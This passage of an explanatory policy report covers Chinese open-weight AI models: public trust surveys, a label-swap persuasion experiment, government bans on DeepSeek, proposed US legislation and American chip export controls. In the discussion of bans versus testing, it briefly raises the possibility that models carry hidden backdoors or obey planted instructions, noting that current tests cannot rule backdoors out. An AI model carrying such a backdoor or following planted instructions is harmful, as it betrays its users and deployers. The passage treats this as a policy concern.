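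The three companies are not a representative sample, and the committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive". Executives at Airbnb had talked publicly about their Chinese models, and the letter to DoorDash cited a social media post by one of its founders, according to the Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026). Companies that keep quiet about their models are less likely to receive such a letter. The report did not establish that any of the three had suffered a cyberattack or leaked sensitive data because of a Chinese model, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak.

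Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish American think tank, said that companies "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost" (Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Chinese industry experts told the Global Times that the inquiry was political and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Montgomery is right that companies chose these models largely for their price. But Airbnb and DoorDash had not ignored security. Both had closed off the easiest way for Chinese law to reach their customers' data, though they accepted the risks that remained in the weights.

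### What people say about Chinese AI

Opinion polls usually measure attitudes toward countries, not particular models. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) surveyed 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries between February and May 2026. A median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. China was the most trusted in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. The Philippines was the only place where the United States was the most trusted.

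A year earlier, Pew asked the same questions in 25 other countries and found the reverse order, with the EU first and China last. Because the countries were different, the two surveys do not show that China has gained trust. Pew has found separately that people in middle-income countries tend to view China more favourably than people in high-income ones, which probably explains much of the difference.

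People's general opinion of a country also carries over to their opinion of its AI. Among Peruvians with a favourable view of China, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view.

In June 2026, 36% of American adults thought China was more advanced in AI than the United States, 12% thought the United States was ahead, and a third were unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 people. The Next Web reported that a Public First poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries also found that many saw China as the leader in AI but trusted it less. Someone can therefore think a Chinese model is excellent and still not want to use it, so a poll about which country is ahead doesn't measure willingness to use Chinese models.

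The survey that comes closest to measuring purchasing decisions is from 2025. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, asked more than 1,000 AI users worldwide whether they would adopt a Chinese model. According to Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*, 71% of the Americans and 87% of the EU respondents said yes, but more than half of each group said they would only use one hosted outside China. If that half is a share of all respondents, not just those who said yes, at most about 21% of the Americans and 37% of the Europeans would have accepted a Chinese host. People who answer an AI benchmarking company's survey know and like AI more than most, so the general public is probably less willing.

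Trust in domestic AI also varies inside China. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 Chinese users about DeepSeek and ChatGPT. Those who trusted institutions more felt warmer towards DeepSeek and rated its abilities more highly, while DeepSeek's advantage over ChatGPT was smaller among those with less trust. We can't tell from the survey which attitude caused the other. The results suggest that being Chinese doesn't help or hurt a model equally with all Chinese users, and that people partly judge a model by the institutions they associate with it.

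### What changes when only the label changes

Real Chinese and American models differ in price, quality and style, so comparing how people react to them cannot isolate the effect of origin. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) avoided this problem in *The persuasive power of large language models* by giving everyone the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, under different names. In April 2026 they recruited a sample of American adults that matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and the analysis included 403 of them. About half read that they would talk to DiscoveryAI, a new model from an American company, and the others read that they would talk to ZhengheAI, a new model from a Chinese company.

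Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with either the statement that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or the statement that social media makes people stupid. The chatbot then argued against their view for three rounds, and they rated the statement again.

On average, opinions moved about ten points towards the chatbot's side, from 25.4 to 35.8. The country label made no significant difference to the size of the shift. In a statistical comparison, the data were about 12 times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one. The study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about 0.28 standard deviations, but not a smaller one. The evidence that the label had no effect was weaker for the surveillance question, where a Chinese label might be expected to matter most.

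The label did affect one measure, "human-like trust", which is whether the model seemed honest and likely to care about its users. Before the conversation, people rated the Chinese model 0.26 standard deviations lower on this measure, a small gap. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for the American model was higher than about 60% of the ratings for the Chinese one. The two groups rated the models almost identically for competence.

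The researchers excluded 40 people who could not remember details such as the model's name and country. Everyone left in the analysis had noticed the label, so inattention does not explain why it had so little effect on persuasion.

This is good evidence that a Chinese label alone does little to protect people from a chatbot's arguments, but much weaker evidence about adoption. Participants couldn't pick a different model, and none of them handed over a passport number or built a product on ZhengheAI. The name was also invented, so it had none of the news coverage that DeepSeek has had. There is very little causal evidence about companies, which make most of the decisions about open weights. A more useful experiment would offer buyers a choice between models and randomly vary the country, price and place of hosting.

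The Trump administration is considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. If the rule goes ahead, Airbnb's guests would find out which company trained the assistant that answers them. Changes in bookings or complaints could then provide a rough test of how much the model's origin matters to them.

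### Why distrust and heavy use coexist

Much of the distrust is of servers in China, which is the explanation that best fits the evidence. The respondents who insisted on hosting elsewhere objected to the location, and Airbnb avoided Chinese servers by running Qwen on American ones. Regulators in Seoul and Berlin acted against DeepSeek's app but not its weights. OpenRouter's rankings cannot confirm this explanation because they count tokens by model, regardless of which company runs it or where its servers are.

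Price clearly matters too, but how far it outweighs origin is harder to say, because for many uses buyers had no comparable American model. The best American open-weight model was tenth in the independent ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese models. When a developer picks a Chinese model from such a list, the choice is weak evidence of whether they would have paid more for an American one of the same quality.

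Downloads of the good American open models are a partial test of how much origin matters. Lambert and Brand compared the downloads of new models with those of others of similar size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had about 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 had far fewer than expected. Developers are evidently eager to use American open models when they are competitive. Some may prefer them because they are American. Others may like that gpt-oss-120b runs on a single large chip, or may have seen little reason to replace one version of DeepSeek with the next. Downloads alone cannot show which of these reasons matter, but they do not support the claim that origin is irrelevant.

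Most of the evidence that governments and regulated firms avoid Chinese models comes from rules, such as the order that became public in October 2026 banning DeepSeek from American federal civilian agencies' systems. Nobody publishes a reliable count of the banks or hospitals that have considered a Chinese model and rejected it, but Menlo's 1% figure and Cursor's caution after SpaceX bought it suggest that firms avoid them. A large firm's lawyers may also reject a Chinese model they think is safe because they expect Washington to restrict it later. The model's origin still matters in that case, but because of American policy.

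### Models under another name

End users often can't consider a model's origin because nobody tells them what it is. Programmers who paid for Cursor in March 2026 saw the name Composer 2, and Airbnb guests with complaints see Airbnb's assistant, rather than the name of the underlying model. This renaming is part of why the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee consider models harder to trace than telecoms equipment.

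This probably happens often, since Qwen is such a common starting point, but no count of disguised models exists. Counts of derivative models include only uploads that name their base. When a company offers an adapted model only through an app or an API, outsiders have no model files to inspect and must rely on other clues, as the developer who identified Composer 2's base did. The committees proposed an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product.

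Consumers' distrust of Chinese models has so little effect on use partly because consumers may not know which products contain them. That cannot explain the companies' choices, since Anysphere knew which model it had built on. Hiding a model's origin also shifts risk to businesses that unknowingly buy software built on it. DoorDash can check the files it downloads and limit what the model may do, but a small firm that buys software containing an unnamed Qwen derivative can do neither. It may not realise that it should test the model for the weaknesses researchers have found in the original Qwen model.

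### Buyers who may trust neither country

A company in Jakarta or Nairobi has reason to be wary of both American and Chinese services, since either government might demand its data or cut off its access. In half of the 12 countries that Pew surveyed in 2026, people trusted their own country to regulate AI more than they trusted China, the United States or the EU.

Open weights suit such buyers because they can run a foreign model on domestic machines and adapt it to local languages. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built versions of SEA-LION, its language model for South-East Asia, on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, and in November 2025 it added one built on the Chinese model Qwen. Singaporeans told Pew that they trusted China and the EU most on AI, but the programme seems to have chosen its base models more to avoid depending on anyone.

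Such a buyer still depends on other companies when it hosts the model itself. The company in Nairobi would need chips, which probably come from an American designer. It would also need the next version of the model, which Alibaba might keep closed, as it did with Qwen4-Max. A smaller firm without its own hardware would have to rent a server, and the large cloud providers are mostly American or Chinese. It might then decide on price, even if it trusted neither country's providers.

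## Government restrictions on Chinese models

Many governments restrict their own officials' use of Chinese models, while companies and private users can mostly decide for themselves. The most common measure bans DeepSeek's app and website from official devices. A few regulators have acted against DeepSeek's consumer service, mainly under privacy law. The United States now also bars DeepSeek's models from federal civilian systems, even when an American supplier runs them, but does not stop private companies from using the weights. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no general commercial ban as of October 2026.

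### Bans on apps and services

The Pentagon's network agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release. The Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from official devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

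| Government | Date and measure | Legal basis | Stated reason | Outcome or status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | 30 January 2025: data protection authority barred DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data | EU data protection law (GDPR) | DeepSeek denied that EU law applied and gave inadequate answers about its use of data | Took effect at once; the app had already left Italian app stores |
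| Taiwan | 31 January 2025: digital ministry told public agencies and critical infrastructure not to use it | Government cybersecurity rules | Data leaving Taiwan | Premier confirmed the public-sector ban on 3 February; private use unaffected |
| Australia | 4 February 2025: federal bodies had to remove DeepSeek products | Direction under the government's protective security framework | Data collection, and orders a foreign government could give | Private use unaffected |
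| South Korea, ministries | February 2025: blocks on government computers | Ministries' own security rules | Data collection and leaks | Private use unaffected |
| South Korea, privacy regulator | February 2025: DeepSeek suspended new downloads during an inquiry | Personal Information Protection Act | Poor disclosure and transfers without consent | Downloads resumed on 28 April 2025 |
| Germany (Berlin) | 27 June 2025: data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google | GDPR and the EU's Digital Services Act | Unlawful transfers to China | Left the decision to the two companies |
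| US states, including Texas, New York, Virginia and Tennessee | From January 2025: limits on use by state personnel | Governors' orders and state technology policies | Data security | Private use unaffected |
| US federal agencies | From January 2025: bans on official devices | Each agency's authority over its systems | Security and privacy | A common order for civilian agencies followed |
| US Department of Homeland Security | 24 July 2026: order to remove DeepSeek and stop buying it | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Data reaching China; security flaws | In force, with yearly review |

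DeepSeek can get some of these restrictions lifted but not others. It satisfied the Korean regulator in about ten weeks by changing its privacy policy and ending a data transfer. It cannot change Chinese intelligence law, which worries the Australian and American governments. A ban on DeepSeek's app or website does not affect its models inside other companies' products.

### The Homeland Security order

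The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) addressed this gap for American civilian agencies by ordering them to remove products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to buy no more. Its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, signed the order on 24 July 2026, but the department did not make it public until 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Agencies must also remove other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reported. An American software firm that builds a product on DeepSeek's downloaded weights may therefore lose its federal civilian customers.

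The 2018 act grew out of a 2017 directive that removed Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus software, from federal computers. An interagency council studies a supplier and recommends action. The homeland security secretary decides for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for the military, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The supplier has 30 days to respond to the recommendation and 60 days to appeal an order in federal court, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The council does not publish its recommendations. The first order did not come until September 2025, when the director of national intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss security company.

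The part of the order that covers downloaded weights has the weakest published support. Most of the reasons DHS gave concern DeepSeek's own service. Mullin cited its servers in China, the access that Chinese law gives the authorities, the personal data it collects from account holders, and the risk that officials' prompts would reach Beijing. None of these applies to a copy that a contractor runs on a server in Virginia. DHS also warned that the models might contain malware or security flaws, but according to IBTimes UK, the research DHS cited concerned DeepSeek's iPhone app. CrowdStrike's finding that R1 sometimes writes less secure code would have been more relevant.

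Agencies that want to keep a DeepSeek product must ask the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, for an exception. Requests were due within 60 days of the order, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). That deadline passed in late September, nearly a month before the public learned of the order. Contractors covered by the relevant clause must make reasonable inquiries, including among their subcontractors, and report any DeepSeek product within three business days of finding it, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

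The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence issued their own orders against DeepSeek without publishing reasons. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), the civilian order is broader because it covers products built with DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer in the civilian order, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. A supplier could therefore comply by switching to another Chinese model such as Qwen.

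### Bills before Congress

Several bills would widen the restriction to other Chinese developers. Republicans and Democrats introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in both chambers of Congress in June 2025, according to The Independent's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025). The bill would direct the council that recommended the DeepSeek order to identify AI systems controlled by foreign adversaries. Agencies could then use those systems only for purposes such as research and counterterrorism, SecurityWeek reported.

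Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill has the most detailed wording. Section 1651 would require the Pentagon to ban models associated with ten companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Tencent, as Zhou described. It also covers "derivative models", whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a banned model. Developers can make one by training the original further, compressing it, merging it with another model, or training a new model on its answers. Cursor's Composer 2, which Anysphere built on Kimi K2.5, would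 probably count. An American model trained on a Chinese model's outputs might also count, even if it contains none of that model's weights. Many cases would depend on the meaning of "substantially", and companies rarely publish enough about their training to show whether their models qualify.

None of this had become law by early December. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate version had passed only in committee by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two. Negotiators could still drop Section 1651 from the final text.

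Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of 435 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Republican chairmen behind the House investigation will lose their posts. Democrats also sponsored the narrower bans on government use, so those bans are more likely to return than proposals that come only from the chairmen.

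### What the House committees proposed

The House committees on homeland security and China made 12 recommendations in their joint report of 20 November 2026. They examined why companies adopt Chinese models and whether American policy leaves those companies a reasonable alternative, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

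The proposed ban would extend the federal restriction on DeepSeek to all Chinese-developed models, in government systems and in work on federal contracts. Operators of critical infrastructure would have to remove the models from sensitive functions, and nobody could use federal cybersecurity grants to buy them, Yeni Şafak reported. The infrastructure proposal matters most to private companies because they own much of the country's power, banking and telecoms systems. Even a bank that sells nothing to the government might have to stop using a Chinese model for sensitive functions. The number of companies affected would depend on which functions officials define as sensitive.

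The committees also want the government to set a standard for recording where a model comes from, and to create an "AI bill of materials". A hospital could then learn that the appointment software it is buying contains a Qwen derivative. The list would be only as accurate as each supplier's knowledge of its own suppliers. The committees also recommend that the government test foreign models systematically, that CISA coordinate reports of AI-related cyber incidents, and that an independent board investigate the serious ones.

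To create an American alternative, the committees proposed a national open-weight programme that would give qualified developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to leading American models for training. Federal agencies would be early customers. Uren called the idea of giving developers this access great but expected OpenAI and Anthropic to object, since it would let competitors learn from the outputs of models those companies sell. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab already publish open models, but Uren judged these less capable than the Chinese ones.

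Reflection AI, an American start-up with about $800 million from Nvidia, released another possible substitute for Chinese models, Beam, in early October. It has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per query, Zhou reported, so it should be much cheaper to run than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If such models match the Chinese ones on price and quality, many companies will switch without a ban. If they do not, a ban will force those companies to pay more or accept worse performance.

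### The Huawei comparison

The chairmen's main argument for acting now is that the United States acted too late against Huawei. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to pay to replace it. The House Committee on Homeland Security draws the same lesson in its report from DJI, the Chinese drone maker. Washington did not restrict new foreign-made drone models until December 2025, when police forces, farmers and utilities already depended on DJI's drones.

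The comparison with Huawei is right about how dependence builds up, but it probably overstates how hard Chinese models would be to remove. Replacing Huawei equipment meant sending engineers to radio towers across the country, whereas DoorDash expected to need at most six months to replace even its most deeply embedded Chinese model. Alibaba also cannot change a downloaded copy of Qwen, while Huawei could send updates to equipment that carriers had installed.

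Models are harder to find than Huawei equipment because companies adapt and rename them, so most of the cost of a late ban might come from finding out which products contain them. An AI bill of materials would reduce that cost whether or not a ban followed, so the Huawei precedent is a stronger argument for disclosure than for an immediate ban.

### Bans or tests

Critics of wider bans point out that a downloaded model sends no data home. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, accepts this but replies that the model keeps its political slant and security weaknesses. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, wrote to the commerce secretary that Chinese models may also contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances", according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. He is right about auditing, but the same doubt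 applies to some degree to every model, and the damage a backdoor could do depends on what the model controls. It could be disastrous in a model that runs a power station, but in a refund assistant it might cost a company some money.

A ban would also be hard to enforce, because governments cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded and may not notice a renamed derivative. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks a general ban could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, because the models are freely available online. He favours procurement rules and published security findings, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

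Procurement rules avoid part of the problem because they make the seller responsible for checking, at the risk of losing its contract. The Commerce Department could go further. According to Just Security, its powers over foreign information technology would let it stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or routing requests to Chinese APIs. Such a rule would affect the largest models most, because few companies can run models with trillions of parameters themselves. It would do little to restrict models small enough to run on a laptop, such as the smaller Qwen models.

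Restrictions would also deprive users of cheap tools. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told lawmakers on 2 December that open-weight models lower AI costs across many industries (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

In July, 32 companies and organisations signed a statement opposing a ban on open weights. They argued that open models keep buyers from depending on one provider and give defenders tools to match attackers', according to *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Xinhua listed OpenAI among the signatories, but *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it was absent from the first list. The statement concerned open weights in general, and Just Security noted that it never mentioned China.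 Some signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them, whichever country they come from.

Supporters of restrictions reply that today's low prices may not last, because Chinese labs rely on state support and have begun to tighten their licences. Companies with simple tasks would also often lose less than the price gap suggests, because they could switch to a cheap American model.

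A Just Security article proposes making testing the main criterion for judging models. NIST, the standards institute that houses the government's AI testing centre, would limit how vulnerable models could be to attacks such as hijacking and jailbreaks. Any model that met the standards would count as safe, whatever its origin. Cloud companies would adopt the standards voluntarily at first, and federal contracts would later require them, as happened with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information. The article calls the centre underfunded and estimates that regular testing would cost about $60 million a year.

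He proposes basing restrictions on the results and offers two precedents. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's products, however well they worked, because Russian law could compel the company to help Russian intelligence services. In January 2025 the department restricted a whole category of technology in internet-connected cars from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The Kaspersky case fits DeepSeek's API better than its downloadable weights, because antivirus software has deep access to a computer and its maker constantly updates it.

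The weak point in his plan is the claim that tests can measure whether a model has backdoors. Current tests can find some backdoors but cannot rule them out. Tests are better suited to weaknesses that appear in ordinary use, such as insecure code or a tendency to obey planted instructions, and they would also catch these in models from careless American developers. A rule based on nationality guards against what tests might miss, but it also excludes sound Chinese models. It makes most sense for systems where one hidden failure could do great harm and a good substitute exists. Gottheimer has proposed a different form of testing, in a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, but Chinese labs would be unlikely to agree to this.

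### Governments that held back and China's response

Some governments chose not to single out Chinese models. In January 2025 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country would host DeepSeek on Indian servers to address privacy concerns. India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices because of the risk of leaks, regardless of country of origin. Britain's then technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said people should make their own choices about the app while officials studied it. Singapore's national research programme has built a language model on Qwen. By accepting the risks that remain in the weights, these governments let their companies keep access to both Chinese and American models.

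Washington has so far taken a similar position on private business. According to Outlook India, Daniel Remler of CNAS told CNBC that the administration may worry about harming start-ups that rely on Chinese models or weakening support for open-source AI. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would encourage companies to adopt American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

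Beijing rejects the case for restrictions. In February 2025 its foreign ministry accused governments that banned DeepSeek of stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology. When the State Department later said that Chinese models spread Communist Party ideology, the Chinese embassy in London called the claim baseless and malicious, according to Outlook India. China also restricts foreign AI at home, where its internet filters block ChatGPT and public AI services need the regulator's approval. The government is now considering limits on foreign access to China's best models, which could take some off the American market before Congress acts.

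## How the American controls on AI chips work

The US government lets private companies use Chinese models, but since 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the chips that labs use to build them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Sellers need a BIS licence to ship chips above a certain performance level to some countries or customers. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses nearly every application. Under "case-by-case review", it judges each application on its merits. The rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the United States applies its export law to many goods made abroad with American technology.

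### How BIS measures a chip

BIS grades chips on total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula doubles MacTOPS because each step is two operations. It also multiplies by bit length, the size of the numbers. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by the length gives a similar score for either. If the scores differ, BIS uses the highest.

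Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368.

BIS also calculates performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. All three chips have an area of about 814 mm², so the density is 19.4 for the H100 and H200 and 2.9 for the H20.

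A data centre chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A second category covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 falls outside both categories. It misses the second category's first threshold pair by 32 points of TPP and the other pair by 0.3 points of density.

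The density test stops a designer from avoiding the TPP limit by selling smaller chips. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit. But its density would still be 19.4, so it would still need a licence. To pass the density test, Nvidia had to make the H20 as large as an H100 but with about 15% of the computing speed.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link to other chips (GB per second) | Memory speed (GB per second) | Treatment for sales to China |
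| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | About 2,000 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | About 2,000 | Allowed until the October 2023 rule |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Restricted since October 2022; eligible for case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Allowed until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Allowed until April 2025, then needed a licence |
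| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Restricted from launch; eligible for case-by-case review since January 2026 |

Neither measure accounts for memory. The H20 does far less arithmetic than the H100 but reads its memory faster, so it is poor for pretraining and much better for inference than its TPP suggests.

### The rules from 2022 to May 2026

The first rule, issued in October 2022, covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). A chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both thresholds. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed to 400 gigabytes per second, left the processor unchanged and sold the chip in China as the A800. It then did the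 same with the H100 to make the H800, the chip on which DeepSeek trained V3. Slower links hurt large training runs, but each H800 still calculated as fast as an H100.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and added performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Nvidia responded with the H20. From 17 November 2023, a seller also needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any company, wherever it was located, if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Alibaba, for example, could not avoid the rule by ordering through a Singapore subsidiary.

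In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools, both of which China needs to make its own AI chips. It also added two rules extending American jurisdiction over goods made abroad, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The law firm says the controls were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and hinder its domestic chip industry. Earlier controls had dealt with memory mostly as part of a finished processor, but the new ones also covered the separate memory stacks that Huawei and other Chinese designers need.

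In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. For many countries, BIS would have presumed approval until the country used up its allocation, then refused further applications, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. It did not formally repeal the rule for another 18 months, during which companies were unsure which of the older requirements still applied.

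In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government imposed the requirement by letter, without changing the published limits, and the new test included memory and link speed. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for unsold stock. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

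In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to sell the H200 and similar or weaker chips to buyers in China and Macau, and began reviewing applications case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the limits at a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, is just within the limits, while Nvidia's B200, at 36,000, exceeds them. The chip also had to be on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia could not design a new one just below the limits, as it had done with the H20.

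Applicants have to meet several other conditions. Total shipments of a product such as the H200 to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to users in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users. An independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States, and the buyer must screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

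The testing requirement also made it easier for the government to collect a share of chip sales. In December 2025 President Trump had said the government would take 25% of H200 sales to China. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, and the government can charge a tariff when they do.

Critics disagree about whether these conditions are too weak or so strict that sales are practically impossible, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The easier review applies only to chips going to users in China and Macau. The presumption of denial still applies if a Chinese company wants the same H200 for a data centre in Singapore, so Alibaba had a better chance of getting one in Hangzhou than abroad.

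On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters test still applied to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. Exporters had asked whether it had lapsed for them, because the Diffusion Rule had moved part of the test into a different section of the regulations and BIS had since said it would not enforce that rule. The guidance also let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice", but it did not define "bona fide", as Baker McKenzie pointed out in *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. In June BIS added that the guidance also covered servers containing the chips.

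### The remote-access rule of November 2026

These rules all covered where a chip went and who received it, so a Chinese lab could still rent time on chips that a Malaysian company had legally bought and kept in Malaysia. BIS closed much of this gap with an interim final rule that took effect when it was published on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) says the restrictions are meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips.

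A seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The same applies if the companies are from the other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Under American export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. The requirement covers servers as well as chips, and applies even if an American company runs the data centre.

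The total is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. For H100s or H200s,

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

so 757 chips stay below the threshold and 758 exceed it. National Law Review (2026) made the same calculation for newer hardware and found that 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s would be enough. Nvidia also sells B300s in racks of 72, and four of those racks exceed the limit.

Pretraining a large model would be very slow for a lab that stayed below the threshold. The illustrative run for a model like MiniMax's M4 would take about five weeks on 10,000 H100s but about 15 months on 757. Those 757 chips could still pretrain a small model, do some post-training or serve a modest number of users.

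WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new threshold notably low. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. That was a limit on shipments to one buyer, though, while the new threshold applies to the computing power Chinese companies can use through a data centre.

Lawyers disagree about how to apply the threshold. WilmerHale understands BIS to add up the computing power that all the companies covered by the rule can access. The Chinese firm AnJie Broad, in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), considers it unsettled whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. If three Chinese start-ups each rent 300 H100s from the same data centre, each uses 4.7 million TPP and together they use 14.2 million, so whether the operator's supplier needs a licence depends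 on which reading is correct.

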